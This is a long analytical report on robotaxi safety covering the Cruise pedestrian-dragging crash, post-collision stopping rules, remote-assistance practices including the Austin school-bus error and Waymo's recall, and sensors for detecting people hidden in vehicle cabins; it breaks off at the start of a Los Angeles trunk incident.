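Within seconds of the impact, the robotaxi sent a three-second video of the collision to Cruise's remote assistance staff, who were contractors in Arizona. Within five seconds, they were connected to its cameras and microphones, with a slight delay, while it was still dragging the woman. According to Cruise's notes from interviews the following week, one of them saw her flung onto the hood and recalled, "You could see and hear the bumps." Another saw that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not confirm these accounts because one of the contractors declined an interview and the other did not reply.

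If the notes are accurate, at least one person recognised within seconds that the car had hit someone. This did not help the woman, because the car moved off 1.83 seconds after the impact without waiting for anyone. Koopman describes this as a failure to ask for help when it was needed.

Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called 911. A bystander called about two minutes after the crash. Emergency crews arrived about six minutes later and used the car's audio link to ask the remote staff to keep it still. Koopman recommends that remote staff call emergency services immediately if they have any reason to think a collision has injured someone. He also argues that Cruise removed the human safety drivers from its cars too early, since a person on board would have noticed the impact and stopped the car from moving again.

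Cruise at first graded the crash as minor, apparently because the remote staff had described it that way. News of the dragging spread through the company only at 3:45 the next morning, when an engineer who had examined data from the Arizona centre posted a message about it. Cruise then failed to explain the dragging to regulators, which contributed to the loss of its California permits.

### Whether the robotaxi could have stopped in time

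Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have avoided the woman altogether if it had commanded full braking no later than 0.78 seconds before contact. At that moment it was travelling at 18.4 mph, or 8.23 metres per second, and was 6.55 metres (21.5 feet) from the point where it hit her. By the stopping formula, a car that brakes at once needs a deceleration of

a = 8.23² / (2 × 6.55) ≈ 5.2 m/s²

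to stop in that distance. At 7 m/s², it needs 4.8 metres. The remaining 1.7 metres give the brakes 0.2 seconds to take effect.

Exponent noted that braking later than this, but earlier than the car did, might still have made the impact less severe. Exponent did not calculate by how much. The table gives an estimate, assuming braking at 7 m/s² after a 0.2-second delay.

| Brake command | Distance to the point of contact | Estimated impact speed |
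|---|---|---|
| −0.78 s | 6.6 m | Stops just short |
| −0.60 s | 5.1 m | 10 mph |
| −0.41 s | 3.5 m | 15 mph |
| −0.25 s (actual) | 2.1 m | 18 mph (recorded: 18.6 mph) |

The third row shows the moment when the car's collision checker predicted an impact. Braking then would have helped a little, but braking 0.2 seconds earlier would have cut the impact energy by about two-thirds.

The woman landed in the robotaxi's lane at the 0.78-second deadline. No system can detect, identify and respond to someone instantly, so a car that waited for her to appear in its lane would have hit her. To avoid her completely, the ADS had to respond to the Nissan's collision, which happened in full view of its cameras 2.1 seconds before the deadline. The robotaxi was then about 23 metres from the eventual point of contact and could have stopped in about 6 metres.

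Exponent nevertheless concluded that the ADS might not have been able to avoid contact even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. The reason for this caution isn't clear from the published figures, because any reaction within two seconds would have met Exponent's deadline.

Exponent's comparison with a human driver has a similar weakness. Exponent allowed two to three seconds for a driver to react to an unexpected hazard at night, added 1.1 to 1.2 seconds for braking, and found that the total exceeded the 2.9 seconds between the two impacts. But a braking car takes longer to cover the distance, so the driver would have had more than 2.9 seconds to stop. A driver who started braking within 2.1 seconds of the Nissan's impact would have stopped in time. The quickest drivers in Exponent's range would have managed that, but most would not, so Exponent is probably right that a reasonable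 human would have hit her.

Koopman objects that Exponent changes its standard of comparison. Exponent accepts that the ADS could accelerate toward a pedestrian based on a precise prediction, as a highly capable machine might, but then excuses its late braking because a human would also have braked late. For the dragging, however, Exponent said that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

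### When to pull over and when to stay still

Cruise designed its car to pull over so that it would not sit in moving traffic, which is the right response to most minor bumps. San Francisco officials had complained for months about Cruise cars that blocked streets, and Koopman suspects that this criticism encouraged the company to make its cars clear the road quickly.

Whether the car should move after a crash depends on the probability p that someone is trapped, the harm D of moving with a person underneath, and the harm B of blocking the lane. Moving is better only if p is less than B/D. If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a city street for a few minutes, the car should stay unless the chance that someone is trapped is below one in 10,000. Software that has just lost track of a pedestrian has no basis for an estimate that low. On a freeway, B is much larger because fast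 traffic may hit a stationary car, so a rule of always staying put may not suit every road.

The simplest rule is to stay still after any contact. This would have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, and it resembles the law for human drivers in China, who must stop immediately after a collision and preserve the scene, according to Zhou and Lin's *Hello robotaxi crash tests China's autonomous-driving rollout as liability questions linger*. But staying still can also prolong an injury. Platform Aeronaut has a copy of a federal crash report about a Waymo passenger who stepped out through an open door while the car was slowing down. The right rear tyre stopped on the passenger's foot and stayed there until emergency crews lifted the car. A human driver who heard the shouting would probably have rolled off the foot within seconds. To do the same safely, the car would need reliable information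 about what was under the tyre, since rolling over a leg or a chest could be far worse.

Staying still also does not protect someone who ends up in another lane. Templeton describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo as it slowed to enter a driveway. The impact threw him into the next lane, where a hit-and-run driver killed him.

A narrower rule would keep the car still if it had recently tracked a person nearby. The Cruise software last identified the woman as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before it hit her, so a memory of even one second would have been enough. Koopman argues that a pedestrian whom another vehicle has just hit a few feet away is probably still close, whatever the sensors show. Someone is nearly always nearby on a busy downtown street, so the car would stay put after almost every bump there and pull over mainly on emptier roads, which seems reasonable. The rule fails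 if the ADS never detected the person, for example because they were already lying in the road or came out from behind a parked truck.

Operators could also require a human to confirm that it is safe to move. Koopman favours a brief wait for remote assistance after a collision, even if the public is impatient with blocked roads. He would keep the car still until the operator knew where every vulnerable road user was, including anyone who might be under the car. In San Francisco, a wait of about five seconds would have brought in the staff who reportedly saw the woman on the hood. But remote staff see only what the cameras show, and they can misjudge it, as Cruise's initial grading of the crash suggests. Giving them a specific instruction, such as to account for everyone who was near the car in the ten seconds before impact, would be safer than asking whether the way looks clear.

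Cameras or ultrasonic sensors under the floor could detect a trapped person directly, but they would have to survive water, dirt and stones, and they would raise false alarms over plastic bags and dead animals. They would be most useful to a remote assistant deciding whether the car could move. In the Cruise crash, a side camera had the woman's legs in view but the software did not act on the images, so a lack of sensors was not the main problem.

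The strongest arrangement combines these rules. After contact with a person or an unidentified object, the car stays still until a human has accounted for everyone nearby. If nobody answers, it keeps waiting. Cars will block some streets after false alarms.

### What Cruise and Zoox changed

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix for detecting people close to or under the car. Vogt and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the evidence did not justify grounding the fleet. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", a situation so rare that it falls outside normal design.

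After three weeks of simulations and a review of past driving, Cruise later estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. That would have been rare for Cruise, which had driven just over five million miles in total. If a fleet driving 3.9 million miles a week, as Waymo's did in the spring of 2026, had the same software defect, it could have one such collision about every three weeks to six months.

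In November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in 950 vehicles. According to the recall report, the defect could cause a car to pull over when it should stay still, including after a collision with "a pedestrian positioned low on the ground". Cruise said that with the new software, the car would have remained stationary on October 2. It did not disclose the rule the new software followed. The recall did not change how the car behaved before the impact, although Exponent had listed the car's failure to anticipate that the woman might enter its lane as a contributing factor.

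NHTSA had opened a wider investigation into whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) records 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, three of which caused injuries. The agency closed the case in January 2025 because Cruise had recalled the software and gone out of business. It did not determine whether the cars had been careful enough before a collision.

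In a related case in May 2025, an e-scooter rider in San Francisco ran into the right rear side of a stopped, empty Zoox robotaxi and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then started to move. Heise's *Amazon subsidiary Zoox* quotes a company statement that the vehicle stopped after turning and did not touch the rider again. The rider had minor injuries.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) traces this to the car's behaviour at very low speed. When the car was stopped or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second, it could lose track of someone lying right next to it and then drive off. Zoox paused its driverless service and updated 270 vehicles within two weeks. It said the new software improved tracking and did more to prevent the car from moving when a person was close by.

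The recall report also mentions a separate system that detects impacts and notifies Zoox's remote staff, which helps only if the car stays still until someone has read the notification. Zoox cited the system as a reason why the problem did not arise at higher speeds, but did not say whether the system had registered the scooter's impact.

What is known about Waymo's practice comes mainly from individual crashes. After the Santa Monica crash, the car stayed in its lane until a remote assistant directed it to the curb, which is close to what Koopman recommends. But the girl had already walked away, so the case doesn't show what the ADS would do on its own if someone were out of sight under the car.

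### The Dallas death

A crash involving a Waymo in Dallas began much like Cruise's. At about 11:30 p.m. on August 7, 2026, an SUV hit a man crossing Maple Avenue outside a crosswalk and threw him about 30 feet into the opposite lane. He struck the left rear side of an empty Waymo coming the other way, fell to the road and later died in hospital. According to Templeton, police said nobody was at fault.

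Templeton reports that, according to Waymo, the car was travelling at 24 mph when it detected the man about 150 feet away, on the far side of the road. It slowed down in case he crossed into its lane, and was moving at 5 mph when he hit it. The Cruise robotaxi, by contrast, was still speeding up after the Nissan had hit the woman. If Waymo's figures are right, its car did what Koopman had asked for by slowing for a pedestrian in another lane before anything went wrong.

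Templeton calculates that the Waymo could have stopped within 28 feet of braking fully, so it had room to stop completely, though there was traffic behind it. He adds that it might have passed before the man arrived if it had been going faster. He concludes that neither stopping nor going faster was a reliable choice with the information available, and that contact at 5 mph is unlikely to have been the main cause of death.

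The crash also shows a weakness in Cruise's old approach to choosing a response. The man in Dallas and the scooter rider in San Francisco both actually hit the side of a car and ended up on the ground near it. Software that pulls over after a side impact could therefore injure someone even when it correctly identifies where the impact occurred.

Police said the Waymo stopped, according to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*, and the company said it was in touch with first responders. Neither account covers whether the ADS registered a collision, what the remote staff saw, whether they called 911, or when the car next moved and on whose instruction. Those details would show whether Waymo's system kept the car still because a person was beside it or simply because it had stopped.

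### The Zhuzhou collision

Even less is known about a crash in Zhuzhou, Hunan, China. On December 6, 2025, a robotaxi hit two pedestrians near a crosswalk. Its operator, the bike-sharing company Hello, had begun trials in the city in August. *Robotaxi Crash in Hunan Stokes Fears of Regulatory Backlash* (Caixin, 2025) shows a video still of residents and police officers trying to lift the car off someone trapped beneath it. *China's first major robotaxi crash leaves two pedestrians in intensive care* (Ngo, 2025) reports that both victims went into intensive care. Hello suspended its service in the city.

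The cause is uncertain. Residents told Zhou and Lin that days of street-sprinkling had left the roads slick. OECD's *AI Failures in Hellobike* (2025), a machine-written summary of Chinese news coverage, attributes the crash to the system's failure to detect a pedestrian who had fallen on the wet road. If so, the failure would resemble the defects that Cruise and Zoox described, which both involved people low to the ground. But the summary is weak evidence, and police had not assigned fault when Zhou and Lin wrote their article.

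None of these accounts establishes whether the robotaxi stopped as soon as it hit the pedestrians or carried one of them forward. They also don't establish whether the software detected that someone was underneath, or whether Hello's remote centre, which the company said could control its cars, intervened.

Zhou and Lin report that on November 28, eight days before a Hello car trapped a pedestrian, another Hello robotaxi in the same city struck a vehicle and drove on for about 200 metres to its destination. The passenger noticed no sign that a human had taken over, but customer service later told her that a safety operator had intervened. If her account is right, the car kept going after a collision that should have stopped it.

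## Asking a human for help through remote assistance

Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco moved off before anyone at its remote centre could stop it. Most requests for human help are less urgent. A car might slow or stop at cones, a double-parked truck or a bus with flashing lights, then send a question to a person at a screen who may be thousands of miles away. The answer can still determine whether the car waits for the people around it or drives on.

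Much of the public information about remote assistance comes from seven companies' replies to Senator Markey, dated February and March 2026. His office published them as one file, which opens with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). Aurora runs driverless trucks. Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, May Mobility and Motional carry passengers, and Nuro supplies its driving system to other companies. The companies were writing to a critic, so their letters probably show each of them at its best.

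### From the request to the answer

According to Waymo's letter, the ADS contacts remote staff when a scene is ambiguous and more context might help, even if it could proceed confidently without them. Software assigns the request to an available agent trained to handle that type of question. The simplest tasks include checking whether the cabin is clean or occupied, and the hardest include suggesting a path around an obstacle. After answering, the agent returns to a pool to wait for the next car.

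Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a screen that shows the agent live video from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional model of what the ADS has detected. The agent can also rewind the video, which helps if someone has just walked out of view. Zoox's agents can hear what the vehicle's microphones pick up and see the ADS's next planned action. Motional's agents have no access to cameras or microphones inside the cabin, so they couldn't check on a passenger.

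Remote agents get narrow questions. An agent might have to confirm which lane a row of cones closes, or approve a plan the ADS has already drawn up. In a statement quoted in The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention when needed feels needlessly alarmist*, Waymo said its questions are often multiple choice. Narrow questions are quick to answer, and software can use the replies directly. But an agent asked only whether a lane is open may not mention a person sitting on the curb beside it.

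Waymo's agents can influence the car's route in three ways. They can mark a lane as closed and leave the ADS to plan around it, tell the car to use a particular lane, or propose an exact path. In one of Waymo's examples, a truck and a Waymo met on a blocked, narrow street. The agent guided the car to make more room by using a private driveway, which it would normally avoid.

The ADS then checks the advice against its own sensor data. Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. Agents answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average, and Waymo says the ADS resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies.

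### When nobody answers

If nobody responds to one of Aurora's trucks, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. A Motional car that loses its connection moves to a safe position or stays in one, and the company can send someone to fetch it. Waymo's cars keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. If one of Waymo's centres fails, the company's software reassigns the work to another centre.

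These plans suit a single car with a bad connection but work less well when many cars need help at once, as happened during San Francisco's blackout in December 2025. Suppose 1,000 cars request help at the same moment, 70 agents are on duty and each answer takes 30 seconds. The last car would wait about seven minutes (1,000 × 30 / 70 = 429 seconds), holding up the traffic behind it if it has stopped in an intersection.

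Waymo has a separate procedure for crashes. An alert asking staff to confirm a collision should reach them in about 100 milliseconds, but Waymo adds in the letter that the ADS is designed to pull over after detecting a collision "with or without this confirmation". Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian when it pulled over without confirmation. There must be exceptions to Waymo's design, or at least delays, because the Waymo in Santa Monica stayed in its lane until an agent directed it to the curb. Waymo has not published the rule for when a car pulls over on its own and when it stays in its lane until an agent directs it.

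### Who answers, and what they can do

The table draws on the letters and on *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on the letters and follow-up questions. The delays are one-way transmission times and do not include the time a person needs to think.

| Company | Where the agents work | What they can do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Answer questions, suggest paths; prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
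| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Advise, change the path, nudge the car; drive it at up to 10 mph | No figure given |
| Zoox | Several US centres | Assess the scene, suggest paths | 333 ms at worst |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | Suggest or approve driving choices | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Nuro | United States | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Motional | Las Vegas | Approve a plan or suggest another | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back to it |
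| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Give information or advice | No figure given |

About half of the Waymo agents on duty in February 2026 were in the Philippines. Agents there need a Philippine driver's licence, training in local US road rules and a clean driving record.

If a Waymo has stopped partly in a fast lane, a specially trained agent on the company's Event Response Team can prompt it to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph and a fixed steering angle. Waymo says it has no remote drivers, but an agent using this tool comes close to being one. The company said in February that nobody had used the tool outside training.

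Tesla openly allows remote driving as a last resort. Its staff can take control only if the car is travelling at 2 mph or less, and software then limits them to 10 mph. This is meant to let them move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide also use direct remote control, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes.

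All seven companies withheld the number of requests from Markey. Waymo called its number a trade secret and argued that it was "not material" to judging the ADS, since most requests resolve themselves. It also withheld its ratio of agents to vehicles, its operating manuals and any list of incidents in which remote advice played a part. Motional said its remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near miss. Its breakdown by type shows that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now. Motional gave no total, so these percentages show only that the mix of interactions has changed.

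California's count of about 162,000 assisted stops in the third quarter of 2026 provides some of the missing information but needs careful interpretation. Waymo noted in a filing with the state's utilities regulator that, without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain the car needed help to proceed.

### Vehicles per agent

In February, Waymo had 3,000 vehicles and 70 agents on duty, or about 43 vehicles per agent. By November the fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo does not appear to have published a newer count of agents, but if it still had 70 on duty, each would cover about 64 vehicles. At the February ratio, Waymo's planned fleet of 20,000 would need about 470 agents on duty at once, though the company says its cars need less help per mile as the software improves.

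The newsletter Understanding AI, quoted in Human Progress' *Waymo reveals key stat 70 people oversee its 3000 vehicle fleet*, considered 70 people surprisingly few. Agents only answer requests, though the ratio would be alarming if each had to watch 43 cars. California's assisted stops average about 73 an hour, which would occupy little more than one agent on average if each took a minute. Agents also answer requests from moving cars and from other states, and demand is uneven. The staffing still looks sufficient on an ordinary day, but it could fall short if hundreds of cars suddenly needed help at once.

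### How far the car moves during the delay

At 17 mph, the speed of the Waymo in Santa Monica, a car travels 7.6 metres per second. It covers 1.1 metres during a 150-millisecond delay and 1.9 metres during a 250-millisecond delay. An exchange with an overseas agent involves the 250-millisecond delay twice, once for the video and once for the answer, so the car travels 3.8 metres. If the agent also takes five seconds to look and decide, the car travels another 38 metres.

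Remote assistance therefore cannot help a vehicle avoid a child who runs into the road, wherever the agent sits. Waymo likewise says that the ADS handles all collision avoidance. Waymo's overseas centres add a tenth of a second of delay each way compared with its domestic ones, a difference Markey's office emphasises, but at this speed the vehicle travels only 0.8 metres in that time, far less than it travels while the agent is thinking.

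Delay matters more in remote driving, because the person steers using a picture that is already out of date. Markey's report cites 2019 research by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, the car moves 1.3 metres in that time, enough to reach someone standing just in front of it. At 2 mph it moves 27 centimetres. The low speed limits make sense, but Tesla has not disclosed its delay, so its safety margin is hard to judge.

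Delay alone can't cause a stopped car to hit anyone, but people around it can move while it waits. A child running at 3 metres per second covers 0.75 metres in 250 milliseconds and 15 metres in five seconds, so the ADS has to check the scene again before it acts on an answer. A faster connection shortens the wait but doesn't correct an agent's misjudgment of what is in front of the car.

### The school bus in Austin

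An agent made such a mistake in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, a school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The street has no central divider, and Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop and stay stopped.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the next moments from video. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended, and the car behind the Waymo followed. Six vehicles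 passed in all, five of them with human drivers, and there was no crash.

Neither a missing US driver's licence nor outdated video from a slow connection seems likely to explain the agent's mistake, though Markey's office asked about both. Waymo requires all its agents to hold a licence, and this agent worked in Michigan, not the Philippines. The Waymo had already stopped for the bus and stayed there while at least four cars went by, so a lag of a fraction of a second would hardly have hidden the signals. The NTSB has not published what the agent saw, how long they took to answer or why they answered as they did.

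The office's other question is harder to dismiss because every company told Markey that its ADS would ignore dangerous advice, yet this one followed it. It probably did so because the agent in Austin supplied a fact that the ADS was unsure of, rather than suggesting a path. If an agent suggests a path through a cyclist, the ADS can compare it with what the sensors detect and refuse. Passing the bus did not require driving into anyone, so a check for collisions would have found nothing wrong.

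The ADS could still have weighed the answer against its own evidence. Suppose it had put the chance that the signals were active at 90%, and that agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

or about one in three. Both inputs are invented, but they show that a fairly reliable agent may not justify driving on when the software had good reason to stop. A wrong "Yes" would have cost an empty car perhaps half a minute. A wrong "No" could have put it in the path of a child. With costs that lopsided, a sensible design would treat "Yes" as enough to keep the car still, and require a second agent's agreement before a "No" could set it moving.

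### A recall for a different fault

A month earlier, Waymo had already recalled its software over school buses because of a fault in the ADS itself. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, describes a feature meant to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the ADS predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car stopping for a school bus could wrongly register that it was in the bus's way and drive on past the flashing lights to clear the road. Like Cruise's rule for pulling over, the feature was meant to keep traffic moving but could set a car in motion among vulnerable people.

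The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On September 22, a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a bus, then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. This was the first event that the company later traced to the fault. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) explains that the agency opened an investigation on October 17 after a media report of one incident. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA considered it very likely that there had been other incidents.

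Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. Between November 5 and 17, the company updated every affected car to prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over keeping out of its way. It filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on December 10, after finishing the repair. The filing lists 12 traffic citations between September 25 and November 14, and no collisions.

The Austin school district said in a letter that five more violations happened after Waymo assured it that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while buses were loading and unloading. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo refused. He adds that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to route them away from buses, but apparently did neither.

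By early January the district knew of 20 incidents that school year, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). Claims Journal reports that in one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more violations. On January 14, two days after the wrong answer from Michigan, another Waymo in Austin passed a bus on a route for students with special needs.

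NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 on November 6, 2026, to determine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after November 17, 2025, the day Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

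That is encouraging, but it covers a long summer holiday, and a car is cited only if someone catches it. Koopman notes that most reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while Atlanta depends on witnesses. A lack of citations in a city without cameras is therefore weak evidence of how its Waymos behave.

The January 12 case also shows why the recall could not have solved the whole problem. The update changed the ADS's priorities after it had recognised an active school bus, so the change does not apply if a remote agent tells the ADS that the bus has no active signals. The number of later incidents that involved a remote answer is not public, and NHTSA may find that this one was unusual.

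### Judging a scene through a screen

Research on human attention may help explain why a trained agent would answer "No" about a bus with its lights flashing. In 1995 the engineer Mica Endsley divided situational awareness into three levels: noticing what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. A driver on East Oltorf Street would have had time to do all three as the bus slowed ahead, but a remote agent joins partway through and has to reconstruct the scene from video within seconds. Seeing four cars drive past could also have led the agent to think that the bus was not loading.

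In 2021, Clare Mutzenich and colleagues looked for published research on the psychology of operating driverless cars remotely. They found almost none, so their review drew largely on other fields. They expected remote operators to have particular trouble with awareness and workload, because someone at a desk lacks the sound, motion and wide view that a driver has.

Older experiments on attention partly support Waymo's approach. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour. An agent who had to watch dozens of uneventful trips would face the same difficulty, but an agent who answers separate requests has something to do each time.

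Rare cases remain a problem because people tend to miss what they seldom see. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. These laboratory error rates don't carry over to assessing a street, but if nearly every bus that agents see has its signals off, they may get used to answering "No". Operators could counter this by mixing in recorded scenes with known answers, as airports do with baggage screeners. Waymo uses recorded events in training and reviews a sample of answers afterwards, but hasn't said whether it includes tests in live work.

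Workload may also affect agents' accuracy. Waymo judges its agents on correctness and handling time, and people who hurry tend to make more mistakes. Typical shifts last nine hours at Waymo, where agents can log out whenever they are tired, and twelve at Aurora. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, which fits the research on attention better than a long shift with a few pauses. None of the companies has published error rates that would show whether these differences matter.

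### Advice or driving

Waymo's description of remote assistance as advice is accurate but incomplete. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and confirmed that it matched the industry's definition of remote assistance. In Austin, though, the advice determined whether a car stayed still for children or drove past them.

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, written after a Senate hearing in February, Koopman argues that a person who tells a car the colour of a traffic light has done part of the driving. He says this happened in a reported Waymo mishap. Waymo had called the agent's reply "just one additional input", and Koopman answers that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer. He suggests that, for the few tens of seconds a request lasts, a Waymo might count as a Level 2 car, which needs a human to supervise it.

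The Level 2 label doesn't fit a Waymo agent well, because a Level 2 driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to brake, and the agent can do neither. Koopman's underlying argument is stronger. If the ADS relies on a person for a fact it can't establish, that person's mistakes are part of the system's safety record, whatever their job title.

Changing Lanes compares remote assistance to air traffic control because the agents help the car through ambiguous situations without driving it. Air traffic controllers don't fly the plane either, but a wrong instruction from one can still cause a disaster, which is why controllers are licensed, work limited hours and have their errors investigated.

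Markey wants federal standards for remote assistance, and Axios reports that he has asked NHTSA to investigate how the industry uses it. His case for transparency is stronger than his case against overseas staff. The best-documented error came from an agent in Michigan, so a rule about location would not have prevented it, though an agent in Manila may well know less about American school buses. Requiring operators to measure and report wrong answers might have exposed the weakness earlier.

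Koopman's test is whether the car and the remote assistant together are acceptably safe. Applying it would require three numbers that the companies don't publish: how often the cars ask for help, how often the answer is wrong, and how often the ADS catches the error. If each of Waymo's assisted stops in California involved one answer, and one answer in a thousand was wrong, agents would have given about 160 wrong answers in the third quarter. Most would probably have sent a car into the wrong lane or left it waiting for no reason, but a few might have concerned a school bus with its stop arms out.

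## Finding people inside who should not be there

One of the simplest questions Waymo's remote agents answer is whether anyone is in a car's cabin. An ADS can drive normally with a stranger lying behind the back seat, and the sensors it uses to avoid traffic point outward. To find such a person, the operator needs sensors that cover the cabin and cargo area, and a routine for checking them before the next rider gets in.

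### What each sensor can detect

Cabin cameras are the most versatile option. Waymo may use them to check that cars are clean, find lost items, help in an emergency and see whether riders are following the rules, according to the Passenger Safety Plan in its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). But a camera near the front of the cabin can't see through the seats, so someone curled up on the floor or lying flat in the cargo area may be completely out of view.

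A pressure sensor in a seat detects weight, and a switch in the buckle detects whether the belt is fastened. Waymo's cars use belt sensors to remind riders to buckle up. These sensors cover only the seats, and a heavy bag can trigger a pressure sensor just as a person can.

Switches in the door and tailgate latches detect whether each is open or shut, but not who has passed through. A closed tailgate produces the same signal whether or not someone is inside.

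A person hiding anywhere in the car adds to its weight. A 75 kg adult adds 3.4% to a 2,200 kg car, which suspension sensors could plausibly detect. Luggage adds weight too, so it is most useful to compare the car's weight before a ride with its weight after the rider has left with their bags. A 10 kg toddler adds less than 0.5%, and the effect of a sloping street on the sensor readings could easily mask that.

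Radar can detect someone who is hidden and keeping still, because breathing moves the chest. When a surface moves a distance d toward the radar, the phase of the reflected wave shifts by

Δφ = 4πd/λ

where λ is the wavelength. At 60 GHz, a common frequency for radar inside cars, the wavelength is 5 millimetres. A chest movement of just 1 millimetre therefore shifts the phase by 2.5 radians, or 144 degrees. A resting adult takes a breath every three to five seconds, so the software needs perhaps 10 to 20 seconds to pick out a regular rhythm, preferably while the car is parked and not vibrating. These waves pass through fabric and foam but not metal. A radar in the cabin ceiling might miss someone behind a steel seat back, so the cargo area may need a unit of its own.

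Microphones could pick up shouting or banging from almost anywhere in the car, but only if they are on. According to its August 2026 privacy policy, Waymo (2026) records audio only during voice calls with rider support or when a rider turns on the microphones. Waymo uses the exterior microphones to detect sirens and has designed safeguards to limit how much human speech they collect. The company might therefore not hear someone shouting from a closed trunk between rides.

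Public tests of this technology focus on small children left in parked cars. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has given credit for child-presence detection since 2023. Since 2025 it has given credit only to systems that sense the child directly, not to those that infer a child may be aboard because someone opened a rear door before the trip. The protocol covers children up to six. Euro NCAP awards points for passing set scenarios and doesn't measure how often a system misses someone in daily use. Robotaxi operators don't appear to have published miss rates for children or for adults in the cargo area.

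### From one ride to the next

A car should pass several checks between trips. The table shows how a person could get past each one.

| Step | What can confirm it | How someone could slip through |
|---|---|---|
| The rider gets out | Seat sensors, cabin cameras | A child stays behind, asleep and low in the seat |
| The doors and tailgate are shut | Latch switches | Someone climbs in before they close |
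| The car is empty | Cameras, radar, weight | The person is behind the back seat, where no sensor covers them |
| The software releases the car for its next booking | A record that the earlier checks succeeded | Someone gets in after the checks, while the car waits |
| The next rider boards | The rider's phone unlocks the car | A stranger opens another door at the same moment |

The software has to check the cabin for people after the doors and tailgate are shut, because someone could climb in after an earlier check. It has to repeat the check whenever a door or the tailgate opens again.

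Waymo checks its cabins for belongings after a ride. If the car detects that a rider may have left something such as a phone or wallet, it plays a message through its exterior speakers and notifies the rider's phone before driving away. Waymo's description of this feature doesn't mention an equivalent check for people. A similar message about an open trunk would be easy to add, and the departing rider is usually still close enough to come back and shut it.

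The inspection for belongings can miss objects even on the back seat, where the cameras should have their best view. *Waymo Passenger Finds Loaded Handgun Riding Shotgun In Autonomous Taxi* (Paoletto, 2026) describes a rider in San Francisco who found a pistol there on November 17, 2026, with a round in the chamber. The rider, a former firearms instructor, unloaded it himself. Waymo later used its trip data to identify the rider it held responsible. A person is much larger than a pistol, but the case shows that a car can leave for its next booking with something dangerous in plain sight.

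An operator can make a check for people very sensitive because false alarms do little harm. Suppose that Waymo checks its cars after each of roughly 500,000 trips a week, and that the software wrongly flags one empty car in every hundred. There would be about 30 false alarms an hour, and a remote agent who spent 30 seconds on each would be busy for a quarter of the time. Each false alarm would delay a parked car by half a minute, whereas one on the road can cause violent braking, as Uber feared. The agent does need to see the place where the person might be, which is a problem for the cargo area.

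### The man in the trunk

On the afternoon of December 8, 2025, a rider got out of a Waymo in Los Angeles and left the trunk open, and a man got into the trunk. The car then drove to its next pickup, near MacArthur Park, which a woman had booked for her daughter.

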